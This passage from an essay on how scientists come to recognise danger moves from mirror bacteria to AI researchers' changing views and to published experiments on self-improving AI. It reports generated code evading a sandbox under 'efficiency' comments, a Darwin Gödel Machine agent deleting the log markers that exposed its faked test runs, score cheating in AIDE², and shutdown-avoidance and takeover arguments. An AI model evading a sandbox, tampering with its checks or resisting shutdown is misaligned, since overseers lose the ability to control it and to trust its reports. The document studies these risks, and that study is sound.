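The risks of mirror life are also uncertain. According to kz24.news, British advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. The experts at the January 2025 meeting thought that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. In the 1970s, scientists could test the suspected danger of recombinant DNA on mice in a sealed laboratory and relax the rules when it proved small. To test a mirror bacterium that way, scientists would first have to make one, which the researchers warning against it want nobody to do.

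Researchers can partly get round this by testing the reverse case. If everything in a situation is reversed, the chemistry stays the same, so an ordinary bacterium among mirror nutrients should fare just as a mirror bacterium would among ordinary ones. *Microbial Primer*, an October 2026 introduction to the subject, recommends indirect studies of this sort and advises against direct experiments. The indirect studies can show whether a mirror bacterium would starve, but they may leave the first step of the argument untested, because a whole immune system is much harder to reverse.

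### What made people look

| Case | What prompted recognition | How long the clues had been available | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A colleague's objection | Months, from when the plan took shape | Before the experiment |
| Mousepox | An unexpected result | About five years, from similar papers | After the experiment |
| Drug-design model | An invitation to speak | At least five years of the company's own work | After the software was in routine use |
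| Mirror life | An organised review | About thirty years, if the first warnings date from 1992 | At least a decade before anyone could do it |

Biologists did not notice dangers steadily sooner as awareness in their field grew. Pollack recognized the danger just from hearing about the plan, thirty years before the mousepox paper and without any of the policies that came later. When the people at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did their work, the term "dual use", an advisory board and a large literature already existed, but none of these had reached them. Four cases cannot establish a trend, particularly when people remember them because somebody eventually noticed the danger. But they are evidence against the idea that a field learns to see its dangers simply by discussing some of them.

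In three of the cases, the prompt came from outside the research group or from a review that brought outsiders in. This suggests that the number of people who hear about a plan may matter as much as how worried each of them is. Suppose each person who hears of a dangerous plan has a 5 per cent chance of spotting the danger and saying so. If ten people hear of it, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 40 per cent. Doubling each person's chance to 10 per cent raises this to 65 per cent, while doubling the number of people to twenty raises it to 64 per cent.

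The calculation assumes that people miss things independently. Colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things, so ten more of them would add less than calculated, and one immunologist among synthetic biologists might add more. What the listeners think they are there to judge also matters. For example, the two Australian committees had written notice of the possibility of a lethal virus, and they checked the containment.

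## AI founders who came to see the danger late, and some who did not

The drug designers in North Carolina had never thought about misuse until somebody asked them to. By contrast, most leading figures in AI had heard warnings about machines escaping human control long before a machine could hold a conversation. Those warnings are as old as the field. The history of these researchers shows whether knowing the argument and understanding the technology is enough to make a builder take the danger seriously.

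### Good's second thoughts

In 1965, I. J. Good made his forecast about a superintelligent machine conditional on the machine being docile, but he still thought human survival depended on building one early. In 1998, he wrote a short third-person biography for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in it that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would keep them from preventing a takeover by the machines.

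The only written evidence that Good changed his mind is a document that Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, gave to Barrat after Good's death. Barrat says he shares its pessimism, which could have biased his account, but he quotes the relevant passage at some length. Pendleton had also told him about Good's change of mind before she went to look for the papers.

Good recognised the danger by 1959, when he wrote that the machines might exterminate people. The reason he gave in 1998 concerned people and their rivalries. He seems to have lowered his estimate of *a*, the chance that those who recognise the danger do enough about it. Nobody knows when he changed his estimate, and he apparently never published the change.

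### Yudkowsky's plan to build it quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than almost anyone to spread fear of self-improving AI, started out trying to build it as fast as he could. He was already worried about human extinction, but from nanotechnology. In *Re: Major Technologies*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He thought the most likely disasters were "grey goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the Earth) and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology.

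In May 2000, when Yudkowsky was 20, his *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced a guide to building a "seed AI", a program that people could write and that would then improve itself. He told readers that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. His *The Plan to Singularity*, written by the middle of that year, called AI the best candidate for creating greater-than-human intelligence. It described nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

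Yudkowsky was already very worried about catastrophe, and that worry made him hurry. Szilard's fear of a German bomb had a similar effect in 1939. Yudkowsky's case is a problem for the view that prior concern protects people, because his general readiness to worry did not lead him to worry about what he was making.

He wasn't worried because he believed in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of autobiographical posts from 2008. He admitted that he didn't know what morality ultimately was, but he thought a much smarter mind would find out and feel compelled to act on it. If it found that nothing was right, nothing would matter anyway, so he concluded that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was. He later saw that he had simply assumed that every possible mind could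 be persuaded to do what is right.

So he saw no need to be choosy about methods. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes his aim between 1996 and 2000 as getting any superintelligence as fast as possible, preferably by simultaneously trying every approach that might work.

### From a small doubt to a full stop

Yudkowsky first had doubts in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support another. Brian Atkins, who funded Yudkowsky's institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. He saw the problem as a minor hole in an otherwise perfect plan, and he wanted to fix it more out of perfectionism than fear.

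Fixing it meant working out how to write a morality into a program. He had never had to think about this in technical detail because he had always assumed the machine would find morality for itself. He now thinks he learned about the problem simply because he spent time on it, and that his reasons for doing so didn't matter.

The result was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document on how to give an AI goals that would make it benevolent. It argued that selfishness and rebellion are products of evolution, so a machine would have neither unless somebody put them there. It therefore advised programmers to design the AI to want them to correct its mistakes, rather than treat it as an enemy to be restrained. Yudkowsky says he still regarded this as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. He gave up an earlier idea for an open-source project but still meant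 to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

He blames his slowly changing beliefs for how slowly his plans changed. He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, and after each step he found new arguments for roughly the same strategy. No single step was large enough to make him reconsider everything. A laboratory could go wrong in the same way if evidence about self-improving AI arrives gradually.

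According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the argument that finally moved him came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought behind it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this third example helped him see that all three are optimisation processes, which narrow the future to a small range of what is possible.

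Yudkowsky has suggested measuring the strength of such a process by ranking all possible outcomes from most to least preferred and finding the fraction that rank at least as high as the one it achieves. If that fraction is one in 1,024 (2¹⁰), the process has supplied 10 bits of optimisation. The score is the same whether the ranking puts human happiness or paperclips first, so a process can be extremely powerful without favouring what people would call right.

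Yudkowsky had missed this because he was thinking in terms of a "goal." People tend to imagine something with a goal as a creature that wants things, and they can easily suppose that a wise enough creature would abandon a stupid goal. It is much harder to suppose this of a physical process that merely narrows down outcomes. On reexamining his 1997 design, Yudkowsky concluded that it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Until it had worked out what was right, the machine would have kept collecting whatever might be useful for doing it. This is an extreme case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would seek the same means.

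Yudkowsky (2008) says in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he stopped pushing ahead with his plan to build a self-improving AI. He had to admit that he did not know how to build one safely and wasn't ready to write code. This was hard partly because people in his field gave credit for code, or at least for being ready to write it. He had argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking, but until then he had never really believed that the project could fail disastrously, or felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me." He suspects that many AI developers can vividly imagine a rival beating them but cannot imagine their own mistake killing everyone.

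### How much to make of Yudkowsky's account

His case counts against the idea that competence is enough to recognize the danger. Nobody was paying more attention to self-improving AI in those years, yet he took about six years to see a danger that he later called obvious. He didn't need a working program or new evidence about computers to see it, so an intelligent person could have had the same thought in 1997.

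Yudkowsky warns that he is not sure of the order of these events, or even the year, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. The messages of 1999 and 2000 confirm the first half of the story, since they show him planning to build a seed AI and fearing nanotechnology more than AI. The second half depends much more on his memory, and it resembles a conversion story, in which the earlier self is always foolish. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. If so, the same habit may partly explain why he was so certain in both his early optimism and his later pessimism.

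He also did not fully reverse course afterward. The institute gave up the idea of coding immediately but still hoped to build a friendly AI eventually. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* objects that success would have given a small group a power to alter or destroy the world that most people would not have trusted it with. It adds that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

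Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was among those who disputed Yudkowsky's new strategy. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg argued that anyone who tried to make AI friendly without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving the problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved it before building would probably lose the race and have little influence on what happened. Yudkowsky replied that safety ruled out many designs from the beginning, so it could not be a separate module finished before or after the rest. Both understood the danger, but they disagreed about whether a careful group that finished second would achieve anything.

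### Hinton and the advantages of digital minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much more than Yudkowsky to make today's AI possible. They worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for that work. In May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced that he was leaving Google. Sara Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management that he gave his age as one reason and said he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

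Geoffrey Hinton had objected to some uses of AI before, particularly autonomous weapons, but he told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to human existence. It would have been hard for him to miss. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI might cause human extinction through an intelligence explosion, was a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* noted at the time. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is technically sweet.

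Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about the danger of AI partly because of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and partly because of a comparison between brains and computers. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* gives his reasons as the rapid advance of language models and digital systems' ability to copy themselves and share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each study different material and then combine the changes to their connections so that every copy has learned all of it, whereas people can share what they learn only by explaining it to each other.

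Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, a figure Bengio cites in making the same point. A model with a trillion connections, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 13,000 years at the speed of speech, but 40 seconds over a network link at 400 gigabits per second. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a listener who already knows a good deal can learn a lot from one sentence, and language models need far more examples than people do. But the calculation doesn't depend on any particular model, and Hinton could have made it in the 1990s, though he apparently had no reason to until the models became impressive.

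Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this would affect the company. That is some evidence that incentives influence what researchers say in public, even when they don't decide what researchers think. He has since looked for solutions too, and in August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. This is close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Yudkowsky had criticised.

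### Bengio's four years

Bengio has described his change of mind more fully than Hinton has described his, and he had clearly encountered the argument before he changed his mind. In 2019 he read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people may lose control of machines whose objectives differ from theirs. That October he joined an online debate in which Russell and LeCun argued about this risk. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not absorbed what they meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

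He lists the beliefs that let him do this:

- Human-level AI was decades to centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them.
- Society would gain large benefits from AI well before it became dangerous.
- Human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it.

All four beliefs depend on human-level AI being a long way off. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by what it could do. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and training rather than any new principle. Bengio had also spent over two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning that language models lacked. If scale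 had achieved so much and his method might supply the rest, human-level AI looked close. He changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, which made the other three beliefs much less convincing.

He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also noticed how little it took to turn a harmless chatbot to malicious purposes, or to make it act on the internet towards a goal. According to a summary quoted in Obsolete, a publication on AI, he also feared that human-level systems could improve themselves and in effect become a new, more intelligent species.

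Bengio therefore had risk awareness by 2019 at the latest, but recognition came in 2023. Russell's book had given him the argument but no reason to think it applied within his lifetime, and ChatGPT gave him that reason. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a slower emotional adjustment, which took all winter and much of the spring.

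Bengio thinks self-deception, and not just the evidence, played some part in his views before 2023. Accepting the argument meant asking whether his career, which began in 1986, had contributed to something greatly destructive, and he believes that people in this position tend to favour reassuring arguments. This is hard to check from the outside, because many researchers without such a stake also thought human-level AI was far away. But he could have asked in 2019 how likely it was to come much sooner than he expected. A 10 per cent chance within fifteen years would have been compatible with a best guess of many decades, and Rabi would not have called that chance remote. Bengio himself now cites the disagreement between Szilard and Fermi.

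Bengio was writing only months after the events, which makes his memory more reliable than Yudkowsky's, although his feeling of having been short-sighted was also fresh. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he has been interested in the topic for about a decade and would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry. He says he had previously discussed social harms such as discrimination and the concentration of power, which fits with his helping to draw up a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal in 2017 and 2018. He cared about the effects of his work but was thinking about effects other than catastrophe.

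He also changed his work, founding LawZero in 2025, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

### LeCun's objections

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has similar training and saw the same language models, but unlike them, he was not alarmed. Their disagreement suggests that understanding the technology isn't enough to settle how dangerous it is.

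He thinks that systems trained mainly on text lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. His record on this is mixed. In January 2022, for example, he predicted that no such system would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By the end of the year, ChatGPT could answer a question about this.

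LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Yudkowsky had said much the same in *Creating Friendly AI*, but he still came to fear AI for a reason that doesn't depend on such a desire. Russell illustrated it in the 2019 debate with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even though it has no desire for power or even survival.

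LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine one open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that if a machine did misbehave, people would notice and correct it. He has proposed AI that plans its actions to satisfy an objective subject to fixed guardrails, and he compares making it safe to making jet engines safe, which took years of testing and refinement. Russell and Bengio doubt that anyone can write guardrails that would hold against a system smarter than their author, and they fear that the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. LeCun expects early versions to be weak enough that people can learn from failures.

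Yann LeCun still holds that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that the fear of extinction is misplaced. His job as chief AI scientist at Meta does not seem to explain these views, since he has kept them after leaving at the end of 2025. But he left to start a company that builds systems which learn how the physical world behaves, which gives him a different commercial interest that fits his argument about language models.

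### Goertzel's objections

Ben Goertzel had held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, which made him closer to it than most critics. His 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reconstructs the argument for disaster before answering it. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve very suddenly and would probably become a superhuman system at odds with complex and fragile human values.

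The word "probably" appears twice, so the conclusion is less likely than either step. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of disaster is 49 per cent; at 30 per cent each, it is 9 per cent. Goertzel doubted both steps. He thought that going from an early human-level system to a vastly superhuman one would probably take years, during which people could study it. He accepted that most possible minds may well be indifferent to people, but objected that engineers do not choose a mind at random. They would design one with human values in view and teach it among humans. He thought a proof of friendliness was out of reach, and expected to learn more from experiments with early systems than from theory.

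These are reasons for a lower estimate, though a 9 per cent chance of extinction would still justify great caution. Goertzel has largely kept his view. In a 2025 response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he again argued that a system's values develop along with its intelligence and depend on how people build and raise it. He thinks many independent groups should develop AI in the open, because he is more afraid of a few companies or governments controlling it.

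### Sutton's welcome for successors

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, accepts a good deal of what frightens the others. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for this work. In a 2023 talk, and again in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that AI systems or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed ordinary humans:

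1. No single authority or consensus governs what humanity does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should prepare for this and can take pride in it, as parents do in children who surpass them. He considers it one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, from life that copies itself to intelligence that is designed. He does not claim that every such future would be good, and he favours teaching AI sound values over trying to control it forever. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay, he and David Silver acknowledge that agents which learn for themselves over long periods would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

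The first premise does not establish that succession is inevitable. Governments have never agreed on how to run the world, but they did agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and to phase out CFCs, without needing a single authority. Even if succession were inevitable in the long run, its timing and terms might not be. The comparison with children also overlooks that parents usually choose to have them, whereas a few laboratories could make this choice for everyone else.

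More risk awareness would probably not change Sutton's mind, since he already expects machines to take over much of what humans now control. He and Bengio disagree mainly about whether that would be a loss, and no demonstration of AI's abilities would settle that disagreement.

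## Academic groups and start-ups building self-improving systems

Some researchers have set out to build a machine that improves itself, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not try to do in their decades of work on neural networks. Several of these researchers cite Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Their papers record what they thought about the danger when their techniques first worked. The papers are imperfect evidence, because researchers write them for reviewers and some conferences expect an ethics statement. But they date from the time of the work, while Yudkowsky's and Bengio's accounts are retrospective.

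### A machine that must prove its improvements

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician whose best-known formulas refer to themselves. The machine would work as follows:

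1. It starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise.
2. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

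The test compares a rewrite with leaving the code alone, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes also beats waiting. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Many provable statements would take too long to prove. Schlak (2026) notes in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that proofs that a rewrite is an improvement are extremely hard to construct in practice.

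Schmidhuber's paper has sections on applications and consciousness, but none on danger. Yet he defined the machine's goal as the reward it expects to collect over the rest of its life, and noted that this allows for actions that extend its life. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a similar reason to stop people from switching it off. The machine would also evaluate every rewrite by its current measure of reward, so it would have little reason to correct a measure its designers had got wrong.

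He overlooked the danger even though he seems to have expected such machines to be powerful. In 2026 he told Schlak that the only limits were the speed of light and the available computing power, and that robots able to build more of their own kind would make possible a "civilization of machines".

### Testing instead of proving

Twenty years later, language models could write working code, and researchers replaced the proof with a test. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, which prompts GPT-4 for better versions of another program, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code and judged each new version by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle about noisy strings of bits.

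The system rewrote only the scaffold, the program that calls the model and uses its answers, and left GPT-4 itself unchanged. The average score rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models. One improved version scored 75 per cent on a logic problem not used in its development, compared with 21 per cent for the original.

The improver ran programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can do. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements and searched them for code that avoided the sandbox. They found it in 42 programs (0.42 per cent), typically with comments saying the change was for efficiency. Adding a warning made no significant difference to the rate. A self-improving system makes many rewrites, and if each has an independent 0.42 per cent chance of avoiding the sandbox, the chance that at least one does so reaches 50 per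 cent after about 165 rewrites.

The ethics statement in "Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" quotes Marvin Minsky's 1966 prediction that the world would not be the same once programs had a real capacity to improve themselves. It gives three reasons for going ahead anyway: the language model itself did not change, experts could still write scaffolds at least as good by hand, and it was better to encounter these problems with GPT-4 in a simple setting than with a stronger model in real use. The first two reasons weaken as the technique improves, and the paper acknowledges that someone could soon bring the model's own training into the loop. The third is a good reason to do the experiment, provided that people who build stronger systems act on the results.

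Two years later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described a system that keeps many versions of itself. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later version may build something useful on it.

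A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. On a sample from SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, the best agent solved 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent at the start. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human programmer might have thought of the same improvements, such as editing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at producing further improvements.

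In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to stop the language model from claiming to have run tests that it had never run. The agent's code put a marker in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in text the model had written, it had made the result up. After 150 rounds, one agent had partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone.

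The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see the functions. Anyone who had looked only at the scores would have chosen the cheating agent. A small laboratory can reproduce the problem that worried Yudkowsky in the case of the tank photographs, though here the researchers noticed it.

Zhang and colleagues warned that if a test leaves out safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify a fault over many generations, and that the code might become too complicated for people to understand or control. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit, monitored the changes and kept a record of each one. They judged that the experiments were never unsafe, but that "scaled up versions" could be. They also released the code. They kept the procedure for choosing parents fixed and left changing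 it to future work. A successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), has already made the procedure that generates improvements editable, and again discusses safety.

### A model that sets its own exercises

Both of these systems leave the language model unchanged. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, trained the model itself on problems it generated. The model invents a small programming puzzle and tries several times to solve it, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model's reward for inventing the puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but the reward is zero if all or none of them succeed. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle it solves once and 0.5 for one it solves four times. The model therefore learns to generate problems it can only just solve.

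This worked without any problems written by human experts. One fairly small model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40 to 50, and larger models gained more.

Zhao and colleagues open their paper by anticipating AI that surpasses human intelligence, but the concern they raise there is that people might no longer be able to set tasks hard enough for such a system to learn from. In their study, a Llama model working on a problem wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and wrote that it had surprised them. They also wrote that they had not addressed how to manage such systems safely and that their method still needed human oversight.

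The sentence is weak evidence of danger. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of science fiction, and this one gained only about three points from the training. The episode is better evidence of how researchers come to recognize risk. These researchers had superhuman AI in mind from the start, but they wrote about its risks only after seeing this strange sentence. Like the mousepox researchers, they reported the surprise openly. They also released the code, models and training records.

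Some work contributes to self-improvement without having it as a goal. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a population of programs that might solve a given problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. Other groups soon built similar open-source systems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Training a language model depends on all three, so an engineer who only wants faster arithmetic may help to produce the next model sooner. Such work is harder to recognise as self-improvement because nobody involved has to think of it that way.

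### Whether the gains compound

Weco AI, a start-up that sells a research agent, has come closest to testing whether self-improvement speeds itself up. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used two agents. The inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score, with a fixed budget for each. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new version does better on data the inner agent never sees. In eight days the system, called AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

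By the definition used here, that run was not recursive self-improvement, because the engineers' own agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agent's gains did not help make the next rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues use the term because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next.

The researchers saw the difference and designed what they call an ignition test. They put an improved agent in the outer role and compared it with the engineers' agent, running each three times for 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion, and more runs would have cost too much.

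This measurement is the closest in these papers to Fermi's neutron count. But Srikanth and colleagues wrote that an agent that passed the test should take over the outer role, and their main text describes no safeguard like Fermi's control rods for that case. They could fairly reply that their system changes only the code around a fixed model, so passing would not have started an intelligence explosion.

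The final agent also cheated less than the original inner agent. On 38 tasks unlike those used for selection, the original raised its measured score without a matching real gain in 21 cases (55 per cent), compared with 12 (32 per cent) for the final agent and 15 for the engineers' agent. Nobody had selected for this, so it is some evidence that self-improvement can make a system more honest as well as more capable, though the final agent had only three fewer cases than the engineers' agent. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could perhaps have exploited.

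The paper cites Good and Yudkowsky, but its main text does not discuss catastrophic risk. It describes the improved agents as complicated and hard to interpret, and treats this as an obstacle to putting them into a product. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem as a threat to human control.

| System | What it can change | How the paper treats risk | What the builders did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
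| Gödel machine (2003) | Any part of its own software | No section on it | Nothing, as the paper is theoretical |
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | The code around a fixed model | Mentions it and gives reasons for going ahead | Measured how often code avoided the sandbox |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code around a fixed model | Discusses it at length | Used a sandbox, time limits and a record of changes; reported the cheating |
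| Absolute Zero (2025) | The model itself | Mentions it after a worrying output | Left it to future research |
| AIDE² (2026) | The code around a fixed model | Discusses cheating but not catastrophe | Hid the final tests and measured cheating |

Among the four groups that ran experiments, Zhao and colleagues took the fewest precautions, even though their system could change the most because they altered the model itself. How worried the builders already were explains the pattern better than how much their systems could change. Jeff Clune, a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, had been writing about the safety of such systems for years, and that paper is the most careful of the five. This supports the view that prior concern affects how researchers do the work. The table can't show whether concern led other groups to give up, because they would have left no paper to include.

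### The dispute over the 2026 workshop

By 2026 there were enough self-improving systems to justify survey articles. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several relatives of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including one that rewrites its own tools during a task. That April, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, was due to host what the magazine Foom called the first formal workshop devoted to recursive self-improvement. The organisers expected more than 500 people.

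David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that this was "unconscionable". He said researchers were treating the subject like an obscure mathematical problem, which showed how unserious the field was about its effects on society. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, who like Schmidhuber works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, agreed that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer, since nobody wants a powerful AI to get out of control. But he said that the work was at an early stage, that the organisers wanted to encourage a wide range of methods, and that research on safety would be very welcome.

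Krueger's charge is too strong for the papers in the table, since Zelikman, Zhang and their colleagues discussed the risks and measured misbehaviour. It fits the workshop better, because the organisers accepted that they had written little about safety in their proposal and on their website. Welcoming safety papers is also a fairly weak measure, because it leaves the subject to people who already care about it. A researcher who has never considered the danger could attend without hearing about it.

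Zhuge had good reason to call the work early. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If a system cannot measure whether a change is an improvement, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

An early stage seems a weaker reason to say less about safety, since the biologists' cases suggest that people are most willing to hold back then. Researchers can also keep calling their work early for a long time, and none of these papers names a result that would mark the end of that stage.

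Part of the reassurance in 2023 was that the language model did not change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that this is the wrong thing to monitor. By its criterion, self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. New tools can enlarge the set without any change to the model. The AI coding systems in the study do level off, but so did human programmers before they had AI tools, so the data cannot show why. Companies schedule safety assessments around the training of new models, so a scaffold that rewrites itself between assessments may go unexamined.

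Researchers have started to publish the kind of safety research Zhuge said he would welcome. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), for example, examines how a fault might persist or grow as each version of a system inherits from the last.

### Clune's reasons for going ahead

Early in 2026 Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round. Richard Socher, who had already started several AI companies, is another founder. According to Schlak, the founders raised more than $650 million within a few months.

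Clune writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an essay on his website, that he has thought about the danger for over a decade and lost sleep over it. He had already co-written a 2024 *Science* article with Bengio and others on extreme risks from AI, and he tells readers who worry about safety that he is one of them. He gives three reasons for building the technology anyway.

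Clune's first reason is that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases, create abundance, protect ecosystems and give everyone an excellent education. These benefits could still come later, so the relevant comparison is between building it soon and building it later with more knowledge of how to control it. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Assuming superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths and a catastrophe would kill everyone, waiting a year would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points, even without counting future generations. If waiting did not lower the chance at all, it would only lead to more deaths. Clune's argument depends on how much safer a delay would make the technology, but he gives no estimate of this.

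His second reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is make it as safe as possible. Even if he is right, the timing is still open, as it is with Sutton's prediction. Clune told Schlak that there was about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. A well-funded company of experts could make it happen sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

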